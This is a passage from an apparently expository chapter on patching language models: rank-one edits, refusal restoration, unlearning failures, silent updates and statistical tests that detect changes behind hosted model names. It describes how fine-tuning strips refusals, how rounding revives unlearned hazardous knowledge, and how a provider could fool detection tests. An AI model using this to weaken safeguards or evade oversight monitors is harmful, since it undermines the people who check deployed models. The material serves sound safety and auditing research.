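A prefix acts on every request, so a developer who wants to correct a single wrong fact might prefer to change only that fact. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues showed a way to attempt this, called rank-one model editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

ROME treats one weight matrix W, in a middle layer of the network, as a memory. When the model processes a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", it forms a vector k, called the key. Multiplying k by W gives a second vector, the value v = Wk, which carries information about the subject to later layers. The researchers found suitable layers by garbling the subject in the input, then restoring the network's internal signals one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer.

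To make an edit, ROME first works out the key k₀ for the subject. It then searches for a value v₀ that would make the model give the new answer. Finally it changes W so that k₀ produces v₀, while disturbing the memory's other contents as little as possible:

W_new = W + (v₀ − W k₀) uᵀ / (uᵀ k₀), with u = C⁻¹ k₀

C is a matrix of statistics about the keys that occur in ordinary text. The formula works because multiplying W_new by k₀ cancels the fraction, leaving W k₀ + (v₀ − W k₀) = v₀. A key at right angles to u produces the same value as before, but one that partly resembles u picks up part of the change, which is how an edit to one subject can affect others.

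The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In Llama-2-7B, a matrix of this kind has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. An edit can alter all 45 million entries, but 4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104 numbers are enough to specify the edit. MEMIT, which Meng and other colleagues published soon afterwards, spreads the changes over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

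Both methods depend on having a subject to look up. A fault such as flattery has no such subject because it can appear in an answer about anything, so correcting it requires a change that acts more broadly.

### Adding and subtracting weights

Suppose a developer has a base model with weights θ_base and trains a copy to behave differently, which gives θ_tuned. The difference

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

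has one number for every weight in the model and records everything that the training changed. A developer can add τ to another model descended from the same base, θ_new = θ + λτ, to give it the trained behaviour, or subtract it to take that behaviour away. The number λ sets the strength.

A developer can make a safety patch by training a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which never leaves the laboratory, and subtracting its weights from the base model's. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.30 in the unsafe copy, the patch for that weight is +0.20. If a customer's fine-tuning has moved the weight to 0.42, adding the patch at half strength gives 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.52. The calculation is simple, but it assumes that the customer's changes and the patch do not interfere with each other.

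Small patches to a model often remove the fault they target. In *Towards Comprehensive and Efficient Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to limit the conflict between two patches with opposite aims. One came from training a model to avoid harmful answers, and the other from loosening its refusals so that it would answer harmless questions. They discarded most of each patch at random, placed the remaining changes where the two patches would conflict least, and enlarged those changes to compensate for the discarded ones.

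Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested the effect of patching every customer's model at the same strength. They applied RESTA, an earlier method of adding a safety difference, to one model fine-tuned on harmful data and another fine-tuned to summarise dialogues. As they increased the strength, the share of safe answers from the harmful model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the summarising model's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

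### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Providers who sell fine-tuning need such repairs because even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless tasks and then gave it harmful requests. The original model complied with 1.5% of the requests. The rate was 7.6% after training on mathematics problems, 18.5% after database queries, and 30.9% after dialogue summaries.

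The remedy is to train the damaged model a little more on one example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. An algorithm picked the example from 256 candidates, and the model was trained on it ten times. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests, and after the repair it complied with none. Mistral-7B went from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their rates before the harmful fine-tuning. Performance on the customers' own tasks hardly changed. A general refusal worked better than a specific one. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the model still complied with 16.4% of harmful requests after training on an example about malware, but with none after training on the best general examples.

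Zhang and colleagues explain the effect through the gradient, which gives the direction in which training pushes each weight. They split the gradient from a single refusal into rank-one pieces. Across four models, the 20 largest accounted for 86 to 95% of the total. The directions of these pieces also overlapped heavily with those from the full set of refusals, with scores between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. One refusal therefore pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as many refusals would.

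The Safety Direction Adapter rests on a similar idea but needs no training. To build it, Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original, well-behaved model, averaged its internal signals for each group, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction v. They then changed selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned model by

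ΔW = λ v (vᵀ W)

This is a rank-one change like ROME's, but it doesn't target a subject or insert a new answer. For an input h, the patched matrix produces Wh + λ v (vᵀ W h) instead of Wh. The part of the output that points along v becomes 1 + λ times as large, and the rest stays the same. With λ = 0.2, the value Han and Takahashi used for small models, the patch strengthens this part by 20%. Because the patch multiplies the existing signal, it can't restore one that the fine-tuned model no longer produces.

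The gains were modest. Han and Takahashi scored models from 0 to 100 on four qualities, with higher scores being better. For eight public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B, the average score for resisting harmful requests rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. For four fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 52.7 to 58.3. But their score for answering harmless requests fell from 41.1 to 33.5 and general ability fell from 43.0 to 40.5, so the average of all four scores went down slightly. The measurements are also noisy. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on a single judge could turn an apparent gain in safety into a loss. The researchers treat the size of the changes as a rough indication.

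In TRACE, the provider does most of the work before any customer arrives. It simulates a customer's harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the model, one small step at a time. After each step, it trains a low-rank adapter to restore refusals while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. Because the copy keeps getting worse, the adapter has to work on both slightly and badly damaged models. The provider then adds the same adapter to every customer's model built on that base.

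Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. With the patch, both models gave safe answers 100% of the time after fine-tuning on purely harmful data. When customers had mixed harmful data into an ordinary task, 94 to 100% of answers were safe, and accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched model's. In further tests with up to 30 passes over the harmful data, the patch kept at least 98.7% of answers safe.

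| Method | What the provider adds | Models tested | Effect on safety | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at One Shot | Brief training on one refusal | Open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, GPT-4.1 | Compliance with harmful requests back to the original level or below | One or two minutes for each customer's model, at 7 billion parameters |
| Safety Direction Adapter | A rank-one change, without training | Open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters | Average gain of 1.3 to 8.5 points, with more needless refusals | One or two minutes per base model, for the smallest models |
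| TRACE | A low-rank adapter trained in advance | Open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters | 94 to 100% of answers safe | About half a second for each customer's model, after one training run per base |

Li and colleagues also retested Safety at One Shot and got much worse results than its inventors had reported. On SafeRLHF, the largest of three harmful datasets, it left only 13% of Llama's answers and 2% of Qwen's safe. Zhang and colleagues had reported full recovery after as many as 1,000 harmful examples, the same number Li and colleagues took from SafeRLHF, so quantity alone can't explain the difference. The kind of harmful data probably matters. Li and colleagues developed a competing method, TRACE, and its training used harmful data from BeaverTails. Much the same researchers created BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, so this training may have helped TRACE on the SafeRLHF test. Still, the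 retest is good reason to doubt that one example is always enough.

### Removing a fault or suppressing it

If a single example restores refusals on many subjects, then the harmful training had only suppressed the model's disposition to refuse, not erased it. This should worry anyone who relies on a patch, because a patch could likewise suppress a harmful disposition without erasing it.

A patch removes a fault if bringing the fault back takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. It suppresses a fault if the cause remains in the model and a modest change of circumstances brings the fault back. A prefix can only suppress a fault, because deleting its 50 vectors restores the old model exactly. To tell whether a change to the weights removes a fault or suppresses it, one has to check whether the fault returns when users rephrase their prompts, when a question depends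 on the edit indirectly, or when somebody trains the model further or rounds its weights.

### Rephrased prompts

A model that has really learned a corrected fact should give it however the user asks. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found flaws in the scoring that had made ROME and MEMIT seem to pass this test fairly well. The usual procedure fed the model the correct answer word by word, so after a mistake the model continued from the right word instead of its own wrong one. The procedure also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid anything false or meaningless that followed.

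Yang and colleagues let the models write and stop on their own, as they would for a user, and had another language model judge the complete answers. Six editing methods that had scored about 96% under the old procedure averaged 38.5% when they were used to correct real errors by Llama-2-7B and tested this way. Much of the loss came from models that kept writing after giving the answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model gave the intended answer, April 1st, but then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

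Rephrasing the question lowered the methods' accuracy more. One edit taught the models that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, using the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the models then had to say who her spouse was. The table gives the share of correct answers in the realistic test, using a corrected version of ROME.

| Model | ROME, same question | ROME, rephrased | MEMIT, same question | MEMIT, rephrased |
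|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.5% | 41.1% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 43.5% | 56.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1% | 57.0% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

More than half of the successful edits seem to still work when the wording changes, so the methods do more than attach an answer to one exact phrasing. But if a developer corrected a dangerous medical error this way, the model would still get it wrong about half the time.

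### Consequences of an edit

If Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola, then Coppola's wife was Grete Stern, and her husband was born in Argentina. ROME's formula gives no reason to expect the edited model to get these implied facts right. It attaches the new value to the key for "Grete Stern", and a question that mentions only Coppola produces a different key.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested such implications with questions that take several steps to answer. For example, after an edit that names a new British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. The edited models could usually recall the new fact but failed badly on the questions that depended on it. Leaving the weights unchanged and having the model consult a separate store of new facts at each step worked much better. For a fact with many implications,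 a change elsewhere in the system may therefore be the better patch.

If the prefix in the bias experiment by Arif and colleagues had removed the association between gender and the situations in the prompts, the model would also have given female and male words more equal probabilities. On a scale where 0 means perfect balance, the gap between them narrowed from 0.64 to 0.26 in Vicuna-7B. In Vicuna-13B it only went from 0.45 to 0.43, even though gendered words disappeared from the text. A test that looked only at the text would have missed the preference that remained in the larger model.

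### Later training

A developer may have reason to train a model again a month after patching it. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that even harmless fine-tuning can easily undo earlier safety training, and there is no obvious reason why a small patch should be more likely to last than the much longer training it supplements.

A later patch can undo an earlier one. In one run, Arif and colleagues trained a prefix against toxicity on Llama-2-7B, which reduced the failure rate to 43%. They then trained the same prefix against gender bias, mixing in earlier toxicity examples to preserve the first patch, but the rate rose to 58%. After a further round of training on refusals, it reached 85%. They also tried freezing each finished prefix and adding a new one beside it. The first prefix stayed unchanged, but the later ones overwhelmed its effect, and the failure rate reached 93%.

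Edits to facts do even worse. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one after another, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the corrected questions correctly, and their unrelated knowledge suffered too. In a smaller trial with MEMIT, the researchers made five batches of 20 edits and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate fell sharply as later batches were added. Limited fine-tuning of a single layer did better over 1,000 corrections, averaging about 40%, which is still poor for a repair.

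The strongest evidence of suppression comes from unlearning, which means training a model to lose knowledge it already has, such as private information or dangerous science. Łucki, Wei and colleagues found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that a small amount of further training on unrelated text restored most of the hazardous knowledge that a leading method had supposedly removed. Unrelated text can't have taught the model that knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

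Deeb and Roger based a test on the same reasoning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They had a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked about the others, which could not be guessed from the retrained ones. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on those other facts. By the definition above, the methods they tested had mostly suppressed the information.

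### Rounding the weights

Quantising a model can bring back unlearned material without any training. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that, after unlearning designed to protect their other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding the weights to four bits, which leaves only 16 possible values, raised this to 83%.

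Their explanation is that unlearning changes the weights as little as possible, to avoid damaging other abilities, and rounding can erase such small changes. Suppose a weight was 0.42 before unlearning and 0.44 afterwards, and the rounded model can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.4, so the corrected and faulty models have the same weight after rounding. If this happens to enough weights, the correction disappears.

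Patching can still work on a rounded model. Arif and colleagues ran their refusal experiment on models that were already at four bits, and the prefix worked. But their patch was made for a rounded model, and a patch made before rounding faces a different problem. An operator who quantises a patched model should repeat the tests on the copy that users will get.

### From small open models to frontier systems

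Researchers need access to the weights, so most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, several of them from 2023. Some conclusions do not depend on size. A prefix leaves the weights of any model unchanged, and an edit that attaches a fact to one subject's key gives no guarantee about questions that start from another subject. The percentages may change with size, and the few results on larger models are mixed.

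Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and all three recovered within ten passes over the single example. They also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training on database queries had raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 12.4%, and the repair brought it back to 0 with almost no loss on general tests. This is the closest thing here to a trial on a frontier system, but the training data was harmless and the damage was mild. The repair also used ten examples, the service's minimum, so the result does not show that one would have been enough.

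Han and Takahashi's results are less encouraging, because their patch did the most harm to general ability and to the handling of harmless requests on the largest model they tried. Part of that pattern may come from the measurements. The fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B averaged only 7.3 out of 100 for general ability before the patch, so their scores could not fall far. A frontier model has much more ability to lose, often in long tasks with many steps. None of these experiments tested such tasks, and an average score on short questions could easily miss the damage.

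The difference between removing a fault and suppressing it also matters less for a hosted model. Its users can't delete a prefix, retrain the weights or round them, so the company can rely on suppression as long as it repeats its tests whenever it makes such changes itself. Anthropic's original plan to limit Fable 5's help with building rival models depended on this control. But users can still rephrase their prompts, and several hundred million of them will try far more wordings than these experiments did. Anyone who downloads a patched model with open weights can also train it further or round it, and may accidentally bring the fault back.

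## What a version name identifies, and how outsiders detect a change

A company that hosts a model knows when it has changed the model, so it can retest after every change. Its customers usually see only the model's name. If they tested the model in March and want to rely on the results in June, they have to work out whether the name still refers to the same model, which depends on what they mean by "the same".

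### What has to stay the same

Suppose a hospital has checked a hosted model's answers to 500 questions about drug doses. The check may stop being valid if the host changes the weights, their precision, the system prompt, a classifier or the routing. Changing the software that runs the network could also invalidate it, because that software does the arithmetic and picks each word.

Hosts already serve different forms of a model under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.

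Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a definition that covers all these layers at once. Let P(y | x) be the probability that one deployment gives the answer y to the prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the other does. The two deployments are equal if

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every answer y and every prompt x in the user's task

Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the provider produces the answers. Two deployments on different chips count as the same if their probabilities agree, and two with identical weights count as different if a filter changes the answers of one. The definition suits the hospital, which cares about answers to its own questions. A researcher who studies what a model has memorised might reasonably care only about the weights.

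### Aliases, snapshots and hashes

Providers identify their models in several ways, and some of these leave much more room for change than others.

| Identifier | Example | What it fixes | What can change behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family name | GPT-5 | A product line | Any part of the system, including the choice of model |
| Alias | gpt-4o | Only the provider's current choice of snapshot | The weights and everything around them |
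| Snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | One set of weights | Serving software, classifiers and, at some hosts, precision |
| Content hash | The code for a model version on Replicate | The exact contents of one deployment | Hardware and anything outside the hashed files |

The model behind an alias can change many times. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat through its API since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' programs would keep working with each new model without changes to their code. Customers could learn about the changes from DeepSeek's release notes. But a safety test of "deepseek-chat" is hard to interpret without a date, because the name alone doesn't identify which release was tested.

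Many programmers rely on aliases anyway. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) scanned 200 open-source programs that use language models and flagged 72 for calling a model without fixing its version. Of the 23 alerts checked by hand, 22 were correct. The paper did not estimate how many cases its tool missed, so the real share could be higher.

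An alias isn't always recognisable from its name. OpenAI puts dates in the names of its snapshots, but since the Claude 4.6 generation Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall describe this practice, yet they list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias elsewhere in the same paper.

A content hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who has recorded the hash can later verify that the deployment is identical to the one tested. This is slightly overstated, because a customer who sees only the hash still relies on Replicate to run the matching files. Still, Replicate could not accidentally or routinely replace a version under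 the same hash, as a provider can with an alias.

### What providers disclose

A silent update is a change that materially affects a model's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. DeepSeek's documented releases were not silent, although the name stayed the same. An update can be silent even if the provider did not intend to hide it or to make it. OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's thinking time, and the change was silent for 25 days, until the company described it in its release notes.

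Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much outsiders can learn about such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, chatbots, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and monitoring. Most questions are worth one point, but those about lengths of time are worth up to three, for a maximum of 37. They fixed the rules before scoring and linked every score to a passage in a public document or an API response.

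The mean score was 16.4, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. The answers to individual questions are more informative.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to call a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots behind the aliases | 2 of 9 |
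| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in a safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Companies document launches and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. Abraham and Bucknall write that "four of nine" companies describe such changes version by version, but they give the score beside it as three, so the correct figure is uncertain. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

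They also scored seven hosts on four further criteria. AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate each met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it served each model, and its disclosure suggests that the other hosts could do the same.

The total scores are a rough guide at best. Questions about retiring old models account for up to 12 of the 37 points, so a company can score well by giving long notice while disclosing little about updates. Cohere's 22 points are out of 35 because the chatbot questions didn't apply to it, and its percentage is slightly higher than OpenAI's. Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study, which made some of its practices harder to check. One author did all the scoring, and the other audited the evidence but did not score the companies again, so it's unknown how closely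 two raters would agree.

The findings that no company met a criterion are more reliable than the total scores, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and system cards for a counterexample to each one. They measured only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records.

### From an API response to a safety evaluation

OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5 is among the most extensive in the sample, but the forty-page system card doesn't specify which snapshot produced its safety scores. It reports scores for models called gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while a developer who uses the API can call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. An auditor can reasonably guess that the scores apply to this snapshot, because its date falls in the month of GPT-5's release, but cannot confirm it.

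The auditor would also want to know which content policy applied during the tests. Like those of the other eight companies, OpenAI's usage policies cover its whole service rather than particular snapshots. If OpenAI revises its policy, an outsider can't connect the revision to the version of GPT-5 that was evaluated.

Anthropic comes closest to reporting results for the exact model that customers use. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. For some of the results on dangerous capabilities, it instead reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the model that customers get.

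Customers would have to take the provider's word for which model they are using even if the evaluation were perfectly labelled. The provider fills in the model's name in an API response, and no company in the sample offers a public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name match the ones in the evaluation.

Outsiders can test a model's behaviour, but contracts may discourage them. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall also count as a restriction on benchmarking. This is a broad reading, since a university that audits a model isn't obviously competing with it. To remove the doubt, Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing. They also propose three kinds of change that would trigger a duty to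 disclose.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Asking a model the same question twice can produce different answers even if nothing has changed, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An auditor therefore has to compare samples of many answers. Gao and colleagues collect one sample from a reference, such as the original open weights run on the auditor's own computer, and another from the API. They count how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token (or character) in the same position.

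If the deployments are equal, an answer from the API should resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each other. The test measures the departure from this with the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD = (agreement within P) + (agreement within Q) − 2 × (agreement between P and Q)

Suppose two reference answers agree in 24% of positions on average, two API answers in 28%, and a reference answer and an API answer in 22%. The discrepancy is 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.08. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor draws pairs of samples from the reference alone and counts how often their discrepancy is at least as large.

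In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantised and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in text so it can recognise the text later.) In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. All of them offered versions of Meta's Llama. Each audit cost at most a dollar, and 11 endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights.

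Chance is unlikely to explain many of the 11 failures. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 1%, which would give about 0.3 false alarms among 31 endpoints, and they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the reference at both full and 16-bit precision. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all four of Together AI's passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this and say the company saw no results before publication.

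A provider can fail the test even when it uses the correct weights. In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3 8B to continue a passage about a book of film interviews. The reference version gave a different publisher or date each time, or none at all, whereas all three of Perplexity's answers named St. Martin's Press and 1988. Different weights could explain why Perplexity's answers varied less, but so could correct weights with a setting that makes the choice of words less random.

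Differences in serving software can have a similar effect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran two open models on their own machines and compared the outputs with those from several API services. They set each system to always pick the most probable token, which should have removed the randomness. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly.

### One letter an hour

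The auditor can learn more from each request if the API returns log probabilities. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, so 0 means certainty and −0.69 means a probability of one half. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare a model with itself at an earlier time. The test doesn't need a copy of the weights.

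The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The auditor repeats this N times in each of two periods. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. The next step is to average the values for each token in each period and calculate

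S = (1/n) Σ_i | a_i − b_i |

where n is the number of different tokens, and a_i and b_i are the averages for token i before and after. With three tokens whose averages go from −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 to −0.50, −1.60 and −3.40, the differences are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, so S is 0.30.

Some variation is normal even if the model stays the same, because a server processes many customers' requests together and the mix affects the rounding in its calculations. To allow for this, the auditor pools all 2N replies, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N, and recalculates S for each split. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.30 or more, the probability of so large a difference by chance is about 0.4%, and the auditor can conclude that something has changed.

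Sending one such request every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues compared the three methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models, made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding random noise. They measured how often each method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probabilities reached 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and Gao and colleagues' test 0.670. The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clear advantage of log probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower price. Many of the alterations were much smaller than the quantisation and watermarks that Gao and colleagues had set out to detect.

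An hourly test at the usual 5% threshold would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but with this rule it would probably miss such a small change in practice.

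The monitoring produced 37 alarms on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two alarms probably repeat others, since they occurred on free endpoints whose paid counterparts also changed. Open-weight models accounted for 34 alarms, although their published weights cannot change. OpenAI's 19 endpoints produced no alarms in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, compared with about six expected at the average rate. Its snapshots therefore seem to have had unusually few changes large enough to trigger an alarm.

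The researchers had no record of true changes to check their alarms against, so the real false-alarm rate is unknown. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

An auditor also can't tell from an alarm what caused it, because new weights, lower precision, a different system prompt and a new type of chip can all change the probabilities. In one case on the host Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, and the researchers suspect a superficial change in how the host converts text into tokens. An auditor who saw only the alarm might have taken this for a new model.

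The test detects some kinds of change better than others. Retraining or quantisation changes nearly all the weights, so it tends to affect the answer to any prompt. A low-rank adapter is much harder to detect. In one of the small models, a single training step with an adapter moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The test can also miss patches outside the model. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, a monitor that sent only the letter "x" would probably have missed the change.

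### When the provider returns only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also interfere with the test by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

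Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to work with text alone. They look for prompts at which two tokens are tied for first place, and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the choice, as low as possible. If the scores of the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the model picks the leading token with probability

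1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens are perfectly tied, each has a 50% probability. Suppose a small change to the model gives one of them a logit lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only to 50.25%, which would take a huge sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few requests are enough to detect the change.

Rounding makes exact ties common, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt at 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set for 23 days, sending each one up to five prompts, three times each, in a daily check. At each check, they calculated the total variation distance, which is 0 if the model gives every token the same probability as before and 1 if its answers have nothing in common with the old ones. They counted a change if the average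 distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

By this measure, 8 of the 53 endpoints changed. One changed because Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters, on 29 January 2026, according to the company's changelog. Together had announced the switch, so it wasn't a silent update, but a customer who trusted the "v0.3" in the name would have been wrong about which model they were using. The researchers suspect that similar replacements caused two other changes, but they could not establish the causes of the remaining five.

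All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues considered a provider that secretly replaces a model with a cheaper one and tries to avoid detection. It could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, or use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. When 20% of the answers came from an eight-bit version, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected the substitution in less than a fifth of trials even when every answer came from the eight-bit version. That is much lower than the median Gao and colleagues reported, which also covered larger models and other alterations.

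Cai and colleagues consider a trusted execution environment the most promising remedy. This is a sealed area of a processor that can sign a statement of which code and weights it is running. The customer must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. In a trial with Llama-3 8B and 64 simultaneous requests, using the environment reduced total output by less than 3% and lengthened the wait for the first token by 16%. The provider would still have to adopt it and publish enough about its software for the signed statement to be useful.

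### Three bugs under an unchanged name

In August and September 2025, Claude gave worse answers although Anthropic had not meant to change the models. The company eventually traced the problem to three faults in the systems that served them. The software news site InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's postmortem.

The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. It began on 5 August, grew worse from 29 August, and in its worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second was a misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPU chips that caused errors during token generation. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, and left odd characters or broken code in some answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions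 for a chip. It disrupted a step that finds the most probable next tokens and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

By Abraham and Bucknall's definition, the first fault was a silent update for about five weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, first gave the dates and named the affected models on 9 September. Anthropic described two bugs that day and said both were resolved. It was still investigating other complaints, and three days later it announced that it had found the causes of all the reported problems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

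Outside monitoring would probably have done little better. According to a list that Cai and colleagues compiled in March 2025, Anthropic's API did not return log probabilities, so nobody could have tracked them. The method based on tied tokens needs only text, but the routing fault affected too few requests to trigger its alarm. Even if every misrouted request had produced a completely different answer, a fault in 16% of requests could raise the total variation distance by at most 0.16, far below the alarm threshold of 0.5. The fault resembled what a dishonest provider might do deliberately by mixing two models in these proportions.

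Users who noticed the decline could not have worked out the cause either. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving money. Willison (2025), in *17th September 2025*, quotes the company's reply that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The detail of the postmortem makes this believable, but outsiders cannot check it independently. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, had the same difficulty when they tested Claude through its website. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the failure could just as well have been chance, and they acknowledge elsewhere that normal randomness can look like an update.

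Better version names or a hash of the weights would not have revealed either fault, because Sonnet 4's weights had not changed. Trusted hardware might have exposed the routing fault if its signed statement had covered each server's configuration, but it would not have exposed the compiler bug, because the chip was running the code that Anthropic had given it.

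## Regressions caused by updates

A customer who discovers that a hosted model has changed still has to find out whether it got worse at their own tasks. The developer's overall scores are little help, because an update can raise the average and still make the model fail at tasks it used to handle.

### Counting what an update breaks

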